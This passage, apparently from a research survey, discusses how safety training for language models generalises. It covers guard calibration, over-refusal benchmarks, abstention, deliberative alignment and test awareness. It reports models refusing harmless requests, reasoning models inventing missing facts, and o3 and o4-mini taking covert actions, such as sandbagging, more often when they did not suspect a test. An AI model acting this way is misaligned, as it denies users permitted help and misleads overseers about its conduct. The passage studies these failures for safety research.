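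A guard's confidence can also fail to carry over, which matters to any system that relies on a confidence threshold. Pham and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A guard that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. On the three benchmarks, the gap was 40 to 49 points for Qwen3Guard-0.6B and 6 to 10 points for UniGuard.

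To reduce this gap, the training compares the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability it gives to the right label on the other versions, and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Removing this comparison barely changed the F1 scores but widened the gap to 25 to 38 points. A guard can therefore classify new inputs equally well and still give scores that make an old threshold useless.

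### Vetoes that spread too far

Training can also make a model refuse harmless requests that only look like the ones it learned to reject. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measures this with 250 harmless questions, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also includes 200 harmful requests for contrast, so that a model can't do well by answering everything. One pair contrasts killing a Python process (stopping a computer program) with killing a person.

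The largest Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of the harmless questions outright and partly refused another 21.6%. Removing its system prompt, the instructions given before a conversation, lowered these figures to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 refused only 6.4% outright, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters.

By the following year, Llama-3-70B could answer nearly all of these questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench*, a larger test of 80,000 prompts. They had one model write harmful prompts and turn each into several harmless ones that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was harmless.

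Across 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, because newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors.

The researchers also selected about 1,000 harder prompts that several strong models had refused. Some of these refusals may have been correct. In a comparison with expert labels, the three-model vote let through 16% of harmful prompts. If one in ten generated prompts was harmful, about 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be harmful, or roughly 1,400 of the 80,000. Selecting prompts that models refuse would tend to pick out these harmful ones.

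Recent guard models do much better on XSTest, but their results depend heavily on the training data. The table gives counts calculated from the published rates and F1 scores:

| Guard | Trained on | Harmless prompts vetoed, out of 250 | Harmful prompts missed, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | AEGIS2.0 | 55 | 37 |
| LEG | ToxicChat | 28 | 57 |
| LEG | WildGuardMix | 4 | 23 |
| ARBITER | WildGuardMix | 12 | 6 |
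| LR-Guard | WildGuardMix | 10 | 9 |

LEG made fewer errors of both kinds after training on WildGuardMix than after training on either of the other datasets, so the threshold alone doesn't explain the difference. Islam and colleagues present LR-Guard's 4.0% false veto rate as an improvement on ARBITER's 4.8%, but the difference is only two prompts, and LR-Guard missed three more harmful prompts than ARBITER did.

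A low false-veto rate on XSTest doesn't rule out a high one on other datasets. The same LR-Guard model wrongly vetoed 4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 40% of those in AEGIS2.0.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar questions

A model can also learn to withhold an answer because it doesn't know enough. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much medicine to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state her weight. Other questions contain a false premise, ask for something nobody knows or depend on personal opinion.

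The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Abstaining could mean saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail or pointing out the false premise. Depending on the dataset, models abstained on anywhere from almost none to almost all of these questions. Making Llama models larger hardly changed the average.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were developed from. It fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects of the reasoning training. Allowing more reasoning tokens raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally lowered abstention further.

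The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can register internally that a problem has no solution without saying so in their answers. These models seem to detect that a question is unanswerable but fail to veto the answer. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning on solvable problems rewards finishing with an answer and gives the model little practice in stopping without one.

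Training a model specifically to abstain has had mixed success on new questions. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), researchers trained models on questions about time and tested them on other subjects. Fine-tuning on examples made the models correctly abstain somewhat more often on the new subjects, but reinforcement learning made them overconfident. Reinforcement learning on easy questions about time helped with hard ones, but not the other way round.

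*Abstain-R1* (2026) shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to harm abstention. It used reinforcement learning to reward a model for abstaining when it should and explaining what is missing. The resulting three-billion-parameter model also improved on two benchmarks it hadn't trained on. The choice of reward probably matters more than the use of reinforcement learning itself.

A separate gate may be easier to train than the model itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on factual questions with Qwen3-14B. On a trivia dataset, a trained answer selector raised the share of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, the system gave roughly 26 right answers instead of 16, with about the same number of wrong ones. Training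 the model itself with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gains. Terven and colleagues still consider reliable abstention across datasets unsolved.

Tests of abstention can count a sensible veto as a false one. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that AbstentionBench divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable. A model that can't solve a very hard mathematics problem may be right to abstain, but the benchmark marks this as a mistake because the problem has an answer.

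### Stated rules or examples

A model that learns only from examples has to work out the rule behind them. If every harmful example mentions a chemical by name, the model may learn to react to chemical names. Its inhibition might carry over better if it is told the rule, because a rule such as "explain how poisons affect the body, but don't explain how to make them" also covers poisons that no example mentions.

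OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues described in 2024, teaches a model the text of its safety rules. A model first writes chains of thought with the relevant rules in its prompt, and a judge model selects the ones that apply the rules well. Fine-tuning then uses the selected reasoning without the rules in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a judge that can see the rules. Guan and colleagues reported better resistance to jailbreaks, fewer needless refusals and better results on inputs unlike the training data.

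A guard model can instead receive the rules each time it judges a case, so developers can change them without retraining it. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, having the rules did not ensure that a guard could apply unfamiliar ones. PolicyGuard-4B scored 87.6% on the benchmark that matched its training but 72.0% on DynaBench, less than two points above a guard of the same size trained on ordinary prompts and replies. DynaGuard-4B scored 75.5% on DynaBench but 59.3% on PolicyGuard's benchmark. GPT-5.2, which had no special training as a guard, did better than DynaGuard on both, so applying new rules may depend on general ability as well as access to the rules.

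The hardest published test of deliberative alignment came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test.

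The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 settings, that differed greatly from the training examples. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. This is strong evidence that the training transfers to new situations, although it did not eliminate covert actions. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers had given it earlier, but they still found misbehaviour when they searched harder.

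These results support teaching rules, but they don't show that rules transfer better than examples. The main comparison is between the models before and after training, and the training included many examples of the rules in use. LEG, which received no written rules, also transferred to most of the topics that Islam and Surdeanu left out. For a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same cases, one with the rules and one without, and test both on the same new inputs.

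### When a model recognises a test

The researchers couldn't rule out that some of the reduction in covert actions came from models recognising the tests. The models often mentioned in their chains of thought that the situation might be a test of their behaviour. When the researchers manipulated this belief, covert actions became rarer if a model thought it was being tested and more common if it didn't.

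A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model acts covertly in 0.1% of the situations that it takes for tests and 1.6% of those that it takes for real use. If it recognises 80% of the test situations, the measured rate is

0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 1.6% = 0.4%

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real use, the rate in real use is about 1.45%, more than three times the rate in the test. The test would therefore give a poor forecast, even though it measured the behaviour correctly.

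More realistic tests would narrow this gap, but researchers also need to know whether the model recognises them as tests. Their main evidence is the model's chain of thought, which may leave this recognition out. Schoen and colleagues warn that this evidence will become less reliable if future models' reasoning is harder to read.

### Causes of poor transfer and their remedies

One explanation for false vetoes is that models react to words instead of meaning, which Röttger and colleagues call lexical overfitting. Islam and Surdeanu tried to prevent this by teaching LEG which words make a request harmful in context. To label those words, they asked GPT-4o-mini why a request was safe and then why the same request was unsafe. They kept the words it picked only if it gave the correct verdict both times, which meant rejecting one question's false assumption.

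LEG scored 2.8 points higher in average F1 on unfamiliar datasets than the same network trained without word labels, in both the 304-million-weight and the 86-million-weight versions. On familiar datasets, the labels raised average F1 by 1.6 points in the larger version but lowered it by 3.0 in the smaller one. The labels also reduced the larger version's false vetoes on XSTest with all three training sets, from 84 to 55, from 16 to 4 and from 31 to 28.

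LEG still relies heavily on a few words. When the researchers hid the word it rated most harmful in each AEGIS2.0 request, F1 fell from 87.8% to 66.1%, and hiding three words lowered it to 37.8%. They take this as evidence that the marked words determine the verdict. The drop doesn't show whether LEG understands those words, because removing "kill" from a request may also remove the harm.

Another explanation is that the harmless training examples are too unlike the harmful ones. A guard trained only to tell bomb-making from baking has not been trained on harmless questions about bombs, such as their history. WildGuardMix may contain more harmless examples that resemble harmful ones than AEGIS2.0 does, which would help explain LEG's better results on XSTest, but the datasets differ in many other ways. RECAP, which trained a model on both harmless and harmful requests, tests the effect of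 adding such examples more directly, but its gains may not come from the harmless requests alone.

Learning from another model's errors can also limit transfer. For example, models that had learned to reset by imitation rarely did so in their own replies. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is the best-tested remedy, both for unsafe text and for the reasoning errors that SCoRe is designed to correct.

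Copying a teacher's judgments carries a similar risk. When ARBITER's verdict disagrees with the correct label, LR-Guard's training leaves out that verdict and the comparison that led to it, and gives the two readings of the request a quarter of their usual weight. The published results don't measure this filter's effect separately. Training on a model's own errors avoids the teacher's mistakes, but the developer may have to repeat it whenever the model changes, because a new model will make different errors.
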